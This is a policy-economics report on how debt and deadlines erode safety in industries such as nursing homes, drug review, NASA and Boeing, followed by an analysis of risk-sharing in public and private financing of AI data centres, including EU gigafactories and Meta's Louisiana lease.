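Cohn and Wardlaw matched a government survey of workplace injuries with the accounts of 2,251 US companies for 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for trends in its industry and state. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries per hour worked were 5.6 percent higher the next year. For a workplace of 1,000 people with the average injury rate, that is roughly 44 injuries a year instead of 41. The increase was 7.7 percent in industries that rely heavily on buildings and machinery.

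Injuries were associated with earlier debt but not with later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing. Cohn and Wardlaw still do not treat this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. A badly run company might both borrow too much and hurt its workers.

Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 the United States let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35. In 2007 and 2008 lending fell sharply, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then. Oil prices also moved between about $25 and $130 a barrel, which changed how much oil producers could spend on their other businesses. In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces at affected companies with similar ones elsewhere. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash cut injuries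 by about 8 to 12 percent on average, with the clearest effects at companies that had more debt. The oil test is weak because it covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies, but a hidden cause could explain the results only if it produced the same pattern in three unrelated events.

Lenders can also apply pressure directly. Loan agreements contain covenants, such as a ceiling on debt relative to earnings, and breaking one gives lenders more say over how the borrower spends money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries and illnesses among rank-and-file staff increased after such breaches, and attributes this to the cost cuts that lenders impose. Earlier research on covenant breaches mostly emphasised the benefits of lenders monitoring managers.

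Some results point the other way. Filer and Golbe, whose 2003 study Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Their sample was small, and they did not compare each company with its own past. The two findings can also both be true, because a company short of cash may keep up whatever an inspector checks while saving on training and supervision, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. In later work with Nicole Nestoriak, Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private-equity firms bought companies, even though such purchases usually add debt. They suggest that companies no longer listed on the stock market face less pressure to meet short-term targets.

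That explanation fits a study by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel (2017), as described by the public-health blog The Pump Handle. Companies that barely met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that beat them comfortably or missed them. As with Madsen's airlines, the harm was greatest where a small saving could determine whether a company met its target.

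### Debt and product recalls

Product recalls give some evidence on harm to customers. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or closer to default, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. To better test whether financial strain causes recalls, they used two shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also found more recalls at companies that had more debt due when the financial crisis began.

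The study's main weakness is that a recall is partly a management decision. Newly appointed chief executives issue more recalls than established ones, which suggests that some companies choose when to issue them. The study's estimate of how many more faulty products indebted companies sell is too low if those companies put off recalls to save money, and too high if their lenders push them to recall early.

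The effect of debt on safety may also depend on how strictly courts enforce debts. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, which compares China and the United States, finds that distressed companies invest too little and have more product failures where enforcement is strict. Where it is weak, heavily indebted companies tend to invest more and have fewer failures. A borrower that expects leniency has less need to save cash by cutting spending on safety. A public guarantee or an expected rescue could likewise reduce one cause of accidents while encouraging the bad investments described earlier.

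### Deaths in nursing homes

The most serious harm appears in a study of US nursing homes bought by private-equity firms, which usually borrow heavily to buy companies and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021), Gupta, Howell and colleagues identified 1,674 homes, out of about 12,400 for-profit ones, that these firms bought in 128 deals between 2000 and 2017. They followed 4.2 million short-stay patients and counted deaths during the stay and the following 90 days.

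The homes took in healthier patients after the purchase, so a simple comparison would make the new owners look better than they were. People tend to choose a home near where they live, so Gupta and colleagues compared patients for whom a private-equity home happened to be the closer option with patients for whom it was not. They found that going to a private-equity home raised the chance of death by 11 percent of the average rate, compared with about 2 percent without this method. Their 2024 version kept the 11 percent estimate.

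Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient-day after the purchase. The homes hired more registered nurses, who look after the sickest patients, and the extra deaths were concentrated among patients at lower risk. Interest payments more than tripled. Quality fell most at homes with larger debts and other liabilities and at those that got more of their revenue from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Government programmes provide about three-quarters of the average home's revenue, so heavy public funding did not by itself protect patients.

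The study can't isolate the effect of debt, because a purchase also brings new managers, new fees and strong incentives to raise profits. The distance method also does not fully account for why investors chose these homes. Other studies found less harm. Huang and Bowblis (2019) used a similar method on five chains in Ohio and found little evidence of worse care, but did not look at deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private-equity owners increased nurse staffing where homes competed for patients and reduced it where homes had few rivals.

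### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, is a natural test case for research on deadlines. A 1992 law let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for a promise to decide 90 percent of applications on time. The limit is now six months for urgent drugs and ten for most others. By 2008 fees paid for about half of the agency's $680 million budget for reviewing new drugs, so missing the targets put jobs at risk. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

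In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his co-authors Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of drugs approved close to a deadline later received a severe "black box" warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 percent of other drugs.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the figures. Douglas Throckmorton, one of its deputy directors, also said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter had counted only about 28 percent of drugs in that group, so the two sides were probably using different time windows or dates.

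In July Carpenter conceded that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected rates of safety problems as 15 percent for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent for 226 others. At the lower rate, about four of the 88 drugs would have had safety problems instead of 13. The finding depends on that difference of about nine drugs, so a handful of recording errors mattered.

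Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the work with more data and showed convincingly that deadlines changed the timing of decisions. Before the law, approvals did not bunch around the twelfth month of review. They did when the limit for ordinary drugs was 12 months, and the bunching shifted to the tenth month after Congress cut the limit to ten in 1997.

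Their evidence on safety is less secure. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. If 5 percent of other drugs received a warning, about 15 percent of the deadline group would have. Safety withdrawals are so rare that the second estimate must depend on very few drugs. In a later study of 560 drugs, described by the medical news outlet AJMC, only 1.4 percent left the market for safety reasons. At that rate, about five of the 337 drugs would have been withdrawn.

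Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. They suspect that the damage happens late in the review, when staff rush the safety label and the plan for managing known risks. But harder cases might also take longer and so end up near the deadline. The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli raised this kind of objection in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they called clear errors in the data, added variables the original study had omitted, and found no robust or statistically significant link.

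In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found a similar pattern without using the legal deadlines. They studied approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64 percent of them, more than twice its share of the year, and approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. This too falls short of proof, because doctors might report more problems with widely used drugs, whenever regulators approved them. But it is harder to explain this pattern by difficult applications, because there is no particular reason for a difficult review to end in December.

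The FDA still works to these deadlines and was meeting or exceeding eight of its ten review goals for fiscal 2025. Even if rushing causes some harm, the deadlines may save more lives than they take by bringing useful drugs to patients sooner. None of these studies measured whether they do.

### Schedule pressure at NASA and Boeing

Accident inquiries can show how pressure affects particular decisions, but they cannot estimate how much it raises risk. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate. It found that NASA had strained its staff, spare parts and training simulators trying to reach 24 flights a year, up from nine in 1985.

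On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The Rogers Commission concluded that the managers did so to accommodate a major customer. In this case, the pressure for haste came from the buyer, a public agency.

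NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch, and the damage let in hot gas during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident partly to NASA's promise to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers circulated a screensaver that counted down to the date. After a large piece of foam came off during a flight in October 2002, they let the next missions go ahead without solving the problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

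Commercial pressure was stronger at Boeing, which developed the 737 MAX in a hurry because its rival Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient aircraft. One of the new planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The majority staff of the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing's efforts to stay on schedule and hold down costs had compromised safety. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required pilots to train in a simulator, which gave it a strong reason to play down the new software.

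The aviation regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of those who answered said they perceived undue pressure. The regulator did not fully understand how much control Boeing had given the software.

All three inquiries examined only disasters. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before Challenger, many on a tight schedule, and all their crews returned safely. An investigator who starts from an accident will nearly always find a deadline, and may give it too much weight.

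### When pressure harms safety

Harm was most common where outsiders could not see the quality of the work. Frail patients who choose a nursing home by distance cannot compare staffing hours, and better public ratings have had little effect on which home people choose. Airline passengers cannot inspect maintenance either, yet the largest airlines showed no clear link between profits and accidents. A strong regulator or a valuable reputation could explain this, but so could large airlines' greater ease of borrowing, and Rose's data cannot separate these explanations.

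The 737 MAX shows the limits of both protections. Boeing had one of the most valuable names in aviation and the same regulator as the airlines. But while inspectors can check an airline's records and aircraft every year, Boeing's own employees checked much of the new design. Concern for reputation restrains managers only if they expect a fault to be discovered and expect to be blamed for it.

Financial pressure seems able to reduce safety even when outsiders are not harmed, though harm to outsiders makes the problem worse. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value fell by 6.1 percent for each standard-deviation rise in its injury rate, so owners paid for many of the injuries, yet indebted companies still had more of them. A firm short of cash can cut spending that would have paid off later. The danger also seems to grow near a fixed limit or deadline, such as a profit target, a loan covenant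 or the last month of a review, because a small shortcut then brings an immediate gain.

Competition had no consistent effect. It was associated with better staffing in nursing homes, where patients could go elsewhere, and with worse decisions at Boeing, whose customers wanted new aircraft quickly and cheaply.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies or inquiries covered an AI developer. For the physical safety of a data centre, the nearest figure is Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate for industries that rely on buildings and machinery. Taken literally, it implies that debt of 80 percent of assets, ordinary for a special-purpose vehicle, would go with about 19 percent more injuries than debt of 25 percent, ordinary for a listed company. This comparison stretches the estimate far beyond the range where it is reliable, and the sample excludes regulated utilities, which run many power plants.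 A careful lender could also demand better fire protection than the owner would choose, because a fire would destroy the lender's collateral.

The findings apply only loosely to AI models. AI models meet some of the conditions for harm, because outsiders cannot easily judge the testing and can be hurt by misuse. But a large developer has a reputation to lose and may be able to raise money from investors in a bad year, which a small airline could not do. Big losses alone are a poor warning sign, because Madsen found that airlines were safer when they were far below their profit goals, and a developer that expects to lose billions for years has no profit target within reach. A revenue target that decides whether the next funding round goes ahead would be more worrying.

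Drug reviews are probably the closest comparison, because FDA staff also decide under time pressure whether the evidence of safety is good enough. But the FDA is separate from the companies that sell the drugs, while an AI developer usually judges its own model. Deadlines could therefore do more harm in AI, because the people who want the product on sale also control the tests, or less, because a developer can move its own release date without breaking a promise to Congress. The December surge suggests that even informal dates can hurry careful professionals, so developers may not postpone a release even when they can.

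The size of these effects should not carry over to AI. The financial studies found differences of roughly 5 to 12 percent in fairly common events, such as injuries and minor accidents. Serious harm from an AI model may be so rare that a company could weaken its testing for years without any visible change in the record. Rose's study had a milder version of this problem, because its airlines had only one fatal accident every six years on average.

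## What governments have signed for in AI compute partnerships

The pressure a deadline puts on a builder depends partly on its customer, who decides when to pay and which delays to excuse. The European Union has published some of the most detailed terms of any government backing AI compute. They cover a planned group of very large data centres that it calls AI gigafactories. No consortium has won one of these contracts yet, so the documents show only which risks the public side intends to take. South Korea, the United States, Abu Dhabi and India have divided the risks differently.

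### The EU as an early customer

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers together with its participating countries. In January 2026, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* added AI gigafactories to EuroHPC JU's tasks. In July, EuroHPC JU published its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Under the call, private consortia would finance, build and run the sites, which are estimated to cost at least €4–5 billion each. In return, the EU and the participating states promise to buy computing time from the winners.

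EuroHPC JU wants four medium-sized sites and three large ones, each growing in two phases. It measures their size by comparing their chips with Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model.

| Per site | Medium (four sites) | Large (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU payment, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
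| Further EU payment, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

In each phase, the EU will pay up to 17 percent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, and the states must at least match the EU's payment. The two phases could bring in €10 billion of public money, but only the first is firm, and the EU's share of it is €1 billion. If the states match that, governments will have committed €2 billion, a fifth of the possible public money. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives a headline total of €30 billion, including the private money that officials hope to attract.

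*The AI Gigafactory*, an article critical of the scheme, argues that such contracts shift public money and control towards private companies. It puts the consortium's share of construction costs at about two-thirds. The true share is higher, because the 17 percent limit applies only to computing equipment and the consortium also pays for the building, the site and all the running costs.

Suppose the first phase of a large site costs €2 billion, of which €1.2 billion goes on computing equipment. Seventeen percent of the equipment cost is €204 million, so the EU pays its full €200 million and the states add another €200 million. Public buyers cover 20 percent of the €2 billion. If running the site for five years costs another €500 million, they cover 16 percent of the total. Other customers have to provide the rest, minus whatever the building and its power connection are still worth at the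 end.

The public contract therefore leaves most of the demand risk with the consortium. Bidders must show that they can find customers, for example with letters of intent, and the tender lets global cloud companies take large blocks of capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) predicts that bidders will need these companies as customers. It cites a European Commission estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65 percent of demand for European data centres by 2028. A gigafactory that depends on one of them would lose far more if that company left than if a ministry did.

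### Why it matters that the EU buys and does not give

In a 2025 draft, EuroHPC JU proposed grants of up to 35 percent. Its later guidance let each consortium choose between an upfront equipment grant and regular payments for computing time. Either way, the public side would have received a share of the site's capacity for five years. The regulation allows both methods, but the July tender offers only the purchase of computing time.

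The site must be ready to operate within 18 months of signing. Payments begin when it is ready and run for five years. This arrangement changes who loses if something goes wrong. The table uses the €400 million of public money from the example and assumes that a grant is unsecured and that nothing can be recovered.

| What happens | Public loss with a grant | Public loss with a purchase |
|---|---|---|
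| The consortium fails before opening | €400 million | None, apart from the lost time |
| The site closes for good after two years | €240 million of computing time never delivered | None, because payments stop |
| Public users need only half of the computing time | €200 million spent on idle capacity | €200 million, less any income from resale |

Like OpenAI in Ohio, the EU pays only for finished capacity. This protects it against construction failure and insolvency, but not against its own bad forecast.

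In exchange for this protection, the consortium has to borrow more and wait longer for its money. At a 10 percent cost of capital, €400 million spread evenly over five years, starting 18 months after signing, is worth about €270 million on the day of signing. The earlier guidance would have compensated for the wait by raising the purchase payments, to about €590 million in this example. The tender instead fixes the EU's first-phase payment at €100 million or €200 million, so bidders that would have chosen the grant are probably worse off, and some may have decided not to bid.

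Public buyers also carry a price risk, because bidders quote a price per chip-hour for the whole contract and computing tends to become cheaper. Prices in the second phase may not exceed the original price for the same performance, but this rule does not require the consortium to match lower market prices.

How much public buyers pay for idle capacity depends on what counts as delivery. The tender describes payments for services "procured and available", while EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of slides summarising the model contract, describes quarterly payments for services delivered. If capacity that stands ready counts as delivered, the contract is close to take-or-pay. According to the slides, public buyers may also resell their computing time. Resale would help if one ministry had overestimated its needs, but much less in a general slump in demand, when the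 consortium would be trying to sell its own spare capacity to the same customers.

### Lateness, failure and termination

The slides list the contract's spending ceilings, its 78-month length, the courts that would hear disputes and the decisions that need public approval. They include no penalty for late opening, no formula for a termination payment and no relief event for delays caused by safety or security work. The slides are non-binding, and the contract takes precedence. According to the earlier guidance, failing to build all the funded phases would probably trigger penalties or even termination. The tender makes later stages conditional on meeting obligations.

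Termination terms matter less here than they did on Spain's motorways, because the public side will not own the site and will have prepaid nothing. If the consortium defaults, the simplest outcome is that the public side stops paying. The public side is more exposed if it wants to leave early, because the consortium's lenders will have counted on five years of income.

The consortium's debt probably gives it a stronger reason to finish on time than the public contract does. If it borrowed three-quarters of the €2 billion at 8 percent, interest would cost €10 million a month once it had drawn all the money. A month's delay would only postpone €6.7 million of public payments, provided the site still met the 18-month limit. If it missed that limit, the consortium might lose the contract, so the pressure would rise sharply in the last months. The studies of loan covenants and drug reviews suggest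 that this is when people take shortcuts.

The site must pass an audit before payments begin. If the audit only measured chip speed, it would miss a gap in a fire barrier, much as lenders' progress reports missed the faults in Liverpool's hospital.

The companies bidding may also have little to lose. The slides ask for a combined average yearly turnover above €200 million and experience of building and operating a site of at least 5 megawatts, though a large gigafactory has to reach 150 megawatts. A special-purpose vehicle may bid. A financial institution will check the business plan, and that check offers more protection than the turnover test, which a consortium could pass with annual sales of a tenth of the site's first-phase cost.

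If a gigafactory failed after opening, selling it could be harder than selling Brisbane's tunnel. A public governance body, with members from the European Commission and the states that pay, must approve substantial changes of ownership or finance. The company that leads the consortium must remain under EU control. According to the slides, the chips also can't be moved without EuroHPC JU's consent. These rules are meant to keep the capacity in European hands, but they reduce the number of possible buyers and the amount lenders could recover. Lenders will probably ask for higher interest or more equity. If a sale falls through, they may also ask the governments that imposed the rules for help.

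### A second phase that depends on a later vote

The EU's remaining €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament have not yet agreed. Bidders must still submit a binding plan for the full site. Once the money arrives, they have 12 months to finish the expansion.

The first phase of a large site needs an estimated 20 to 50 megawatts of power, and the full site needs at least 150. Since new grid connections can take years, a consortium that means to expand within 12 months has to secure land and power long before it knows whether the second payment will come. If it doesn't come, the consortium might own a connection three times as large as it needs. It would then have a strong case for asking governments to finish the project they encouraged, and Dewatripont and Maskin's model predicts that a creditor in this position often pays. The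 tender doesn't list any of this as a firm liability, and it calls its figures for 2028 and later illustrative.

National pledges are further behind. According to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026), Spain and Portugal have committed €200 million to the first phase, the amount a large site requires, and Spain has added €50 million for the second. Since the states must match EU funding, Spain's €50 million would bring in only €50 million of the possible €800 million from the EU. Spain can raise its pledge later, and would have a reason to if a site on its territory were only half expanded.

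This is a softer version of the bailout that no parliament has voted for. Legislators will vote on the second phase only after the first has created pressure to approve it, but they vote on the first phase in advance. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027 because some countries had not finished their budget procedures and could not yet commit the money.

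### How many bidders there are

The European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) counted 76 non-binding proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. By June 2026 the field had shrunk from about 70 companies to about ten, according to The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga also reported in *EU's AI Data Center Plans Stumble Due to Delays, Funding Issues* that delays and money problems had alienated some potential partners.

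The original deadline for all bids was 12 November. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA tras no recibir* (2026) reported an extension to 3 December after no offers had arrived. The absence of offers is weak evidence of a lack of bidders, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies tend to submit at the last moment. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU told bidders to resubmit everything already in the system for technical reasons, so any earlier count of bids would mean little. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports a further extension to 30 December, presumably for the large sites, because medium-sized ones already had until February. The Commission still expects to choose winners early in 2027.

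At least two groups were preparing bids in November. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) lists Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton as partners. Catalonia's regional government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for a project at Móra la Nova, according to *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA de Móra* (Segre, 2026). The number of final bids will affect who bears the risk, because a government with only one bidder has little power to refuse terms that are easier on the bidder.

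### South Korea: no bidders until the state took more risk

In early 2025 South Korea's government proposed a joint company for its National AI Computing Center, with public investors holding 51 percent and private ones 49 percent, and offered low-interest loans from state banks. Private partners would have had to buy back the public shares if the state asked them to. The tender closed in May 2025 without a bid, as did a second one in June.

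The buyback clause let the state leave without a loss. Suppose the state, which controls the company, puts in 204 billion won of equity and the private partners put in 196 billion. If the company's value then falls by 60 percent and the state sells its shares to the partners for the original 204 billion, they will have paid 400 billion for a company worth 160 billion. They will have lost 240 billion, more than their original stake.

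In September 2025 the government cut the public share to below 30 percent, dropped the buyback obligation and relaxed a requirement that the centre use Korean chips. In October a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's technology services arm, submitted the only bid. With a public share of 30 percent and no buyback, the same fall in value would cost the state 72 billion won and the private partners 168 billion won.

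The government changed several terms at once, so the case cannot show which one mattered most. Control was probably important, since few companies would accept most of the losses with a minority of the votes. The new terms were a concession, but they arguably also make more economic sense, because the partners who now bear most of the losses also run the centre and can do most to prevent them. However, the state had no rival offer to compare them with when it accepted.

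### American land and loans

The United States has relied more on land and energy finance. In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres and power plants. The Ohio campus also uses federal land. When the government provides land, it risks little beyond lost rent and clean-up costs, although clean-up can be expensive at former nuclear sites.

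Federal loans and loan guarantees to the energy companies that supply data centres create a larger and more conventional exposure. In October 2025 the Department of Energy guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by a subsidiary of American Electric Power to rebuild transmission lines. In November it lent $1 billion to Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years.

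The two loans carry different risks. Microsoft's contract protects the reactor's income from weak demand, so the main risk is that the restart runs late or over budget, as nuclear projects often do. The transmission lines serve many customers and would still be useful if a data centre closed. Neither loan makes taxpayers directly liable for an AI company's debts.

A US presidential order of July 2025 told the Department of Commerce to offer financial support to large data-centre projects, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and off-take contracts. Some AI executives have also raised the idea of federal guarantees for computing itself. The order allows many kinds of public liability, but the public can lose money only through the agreements officials sign under it.

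### Gulf states as shareholders

Abu Dhabi, by contrast, has taken equity, which absorbs losses first. MGX, an investment company set up by the emirate's sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI group G42, was one of the four initial shareholders of Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025.

This protects American taxpayers because a foreign state's money would absorb the project's losses before they reached anyone who might ask Washington for help. But it spreads the risk less than it may appear to, because MGX has also invested in OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay for its computing, the fund could lose money on both OpenAI and the building. G42 is building another Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI is again an important customer.

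A sovereign fund that invests for the long term and has no borrowed money can wait out a slump that would bankrupt an SPV. It can also keep financing a poor project for diplomatic reasons, which would give the project a soft budget constraint, with another country covering its losses.

### India: paying only for what people use

India leaves the risk of idle chips mostly with private cloud companies. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024, companies offer computing time at prices set through tenders, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the bill for approved researchers, start-ups and public bodies. By mid-2025, the companies had offered more than 34,000 chips.

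If a user rents 100 rupees' worth of time, the government pays at most 40. If nobody rents, it pays nothing, and the chips' owner bears the loss. If a supplier fails, the government holds no asset and owes no debt. Because the subsidy guarantees no particular income, it gives lenders little reason to finance a new site. It works best where companies already have chips or can find other customers. The EU's advance purchase has a greater effect on construction but requires five years of commitments.

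### A French withdrawal and Alberta's zero

A public body can avoid financial liabilities and still lose if a project does not go ahead. In February 2025 the neocloud Fluidstack signed a memorandum with the French government for a 1-gigawatt AI campus, with a planned first investment of €10 billion. In March 2026 it reportedly withdrew from a French site. Memoranda usually bind neither side, so the direct public loss was probably small: officials' time and any land or grid capacity held back from others. Held land or capacity can be valuable where grid connections take years. A deposit that the developer forfeits if it withdraws would cover part of that loss.

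The Canadian province of Alberta, which has courted data centres that supply their own power, says its exposure is zero. That is true of explicit liabilities if the province has made no loans, guarantees or purchases, but it leaves out implicit liabilities. A bankrupt owner might not remove a gas-fired campus's turbines, pipes and buildings. Alberta has had a similar problem with oil and gas wells. The industry is supposed to pay to clean up wells whose owners have failed, but in 2017 the province lent C$235 million to the association that does the work.

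The figure of zero also leaves out the pressure to rescue a campus that a town or public service had come to depend on. It would be more accurate to say that Alberta has no contractual exposure, and to estimate what a failure might lead it to spend.

### Tax relief costs more when data centres succeed

Unlike a guarantee, tax relief costs a government more as companies build more, even if no one defaults. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, often without an annual limit. Texas officials had expected the exemption to cost about $130 million in the 2025 fiscal year, but less than two years later they raised the estimate to about $1 billion because companies had bought far more equipment than forecast.

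Chips make tax exemptions for compute facilities more expensive than exemptions for ordinary buildings. At a tax rate of 6 percent, a state that exempts $10 billion of equipment forgoes $600 million in revenue. If the owner replaces the chips after five years and the exemption still applies, the state forgoes a similar sum again. The state would not have collected all of this revenue without the exemption, because some companies would have built elsewhere, but nobody can observe how many.

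An annual limit would turn an open-ended cost into a known one. Legislators would have to vote before the cost could exceed the limit, as Brazil's did when they raised the limit on payments to PPPs. Texas legislators also voted for the law that gave up state revenue, but they could not tell from the vote how much they were spending.

### Safety, security and screening duties

The conditions attached to these schemes mostly concern who may use the computers and where data may go.

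| Arrangement | Duty | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Screen users, protect sites and keep core operational data in the EU | The consortium |
| US federal sites, order of January 2025 | Meet security standards and assess models' effects on national security | Developers using the sites |
| US chip exports to Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, approved in November 2025 | Meet security and reporting conditions | The companies receiving the chips |

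The gigafactory tender has the broadest screening rule. It covers the whole site, including capacity that a cloud company rents and resells. The public governance body must approve access by an organisation outside the EU in advance if that access might threaten the EU's security or interests. Sites used for sensitive work, such as defence-related research, also need stronger physical security and must follow the EU's cybersecurity directive.

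However, the consortium does the screening and earns money from the customers it admits. The governance body monitors the process and may suggest further measures. That is better than no oversight, but, as at Boeing, the company checks its own work. The consortium would be most tempted to admit a doubtful customer when half the chips were idle and interest was due, which is also when the governance body would be most worried about the site's finances.

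The tender requires gigafactories to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Those duties apply to developers that sell in the EU wherever they train, whether or not they use a gigafactory. The purchase gives the EU some leverage over the site's operator but very little over how long a customer tests its model before release.

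The United States came closer to tying the use of public land to model testing. President Biden's order of January 2025 required developers on selected federal sites to assess the national-security implications of the models they built there and to pay the full cost of construction and operation. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before the Department of Energy had chosen developers for its four sites. It is therefore unknown whether the assessment requirement would have led to more testing or sent developers to private land, where it did not apply.

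Even a strict duty can conflict with the payment terms. Under the example contract, public buyers pay about €1.5 million a week. If the operator goes offline for two weeks to repair a security flaw and the contract treats this as a failure to deliver, it loses about €3 million of public income, on top of whatever it owes other customers. A relief clause covering only closures ordered by an independent inspector would remove that penalty, and EuroHPC JU could add one before the first consortium signs.

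## Where losses fall under private leases, guarantees and electricity tariffs

The EU's buyers would cover only part of a gigafactory's costs, and most large American campuses have no public customer at all. Lenders to those campuses rely on a tenant's promise to pay rent, and a richer company may guarantee the payments if the tenant defaults. Utilities build power plants and lines expecting both companies to meet their obligations. When one of them doesn't, the loss passes to the next party exposed, which can include households through their electricity bills.

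### Meta's lease in Louisiana

In October 2025 Meta moved Hyperion, a campus it is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, into a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The partners expect to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment. That sum excludes the chips, so the venture's lenders depend on the value of the buildings and hardly at all on the value of the computers.

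An SPV called Beignet Investor raised the debt by selling $27.3 billion of bonds, which pay 6.58 percent interest and mature in May 2049. Meta named the bond manager PIMCO as a buyer. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025). Both firms mostly invest other people's savings. *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026), from the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, lists institutional investors behind Blue Owl's funds.

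Meta will rent the whole campus once it is finished, but for only four years at a time. The property news outlet Bisnow reports that leases of this size normally last at least ten years, and that Meta wants the flexibility because it cannot be sure how much training capacity it will need. The four-year lease also adds much less to Meta's reported debts than a 20-year lease would, because American accounting rules make a company record rent for a renewal period only if it is reasonably certain to renew.

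Few investors would lend until 2049 against a four-year lease alone, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a tenant's promise to make up the shortfall if a building is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, and Meta says its payment is capped. The environmental law group Earthjustice described the order of payment in a filing to Louisiana's utility regulator, *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*. If Meta leaves, Beignet sells the campus, repays the bondholders first and then pays Blue Owl, and Meta covers any shortfall.

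Suppose that when Meta leaves, the bondholders are still owed $26 billion and Blue Owl $3 billion, and Meta's payment is capped at $12 billion. These figures are invented and ignore Meta's own 20 percent stake.

| The campus sells for | Meta pays | Bondholders lose | Blue Owl loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $20 billion | $9 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
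| $12 billion, and Meta cannot pay | 0 | $14 billion | $3 billion |

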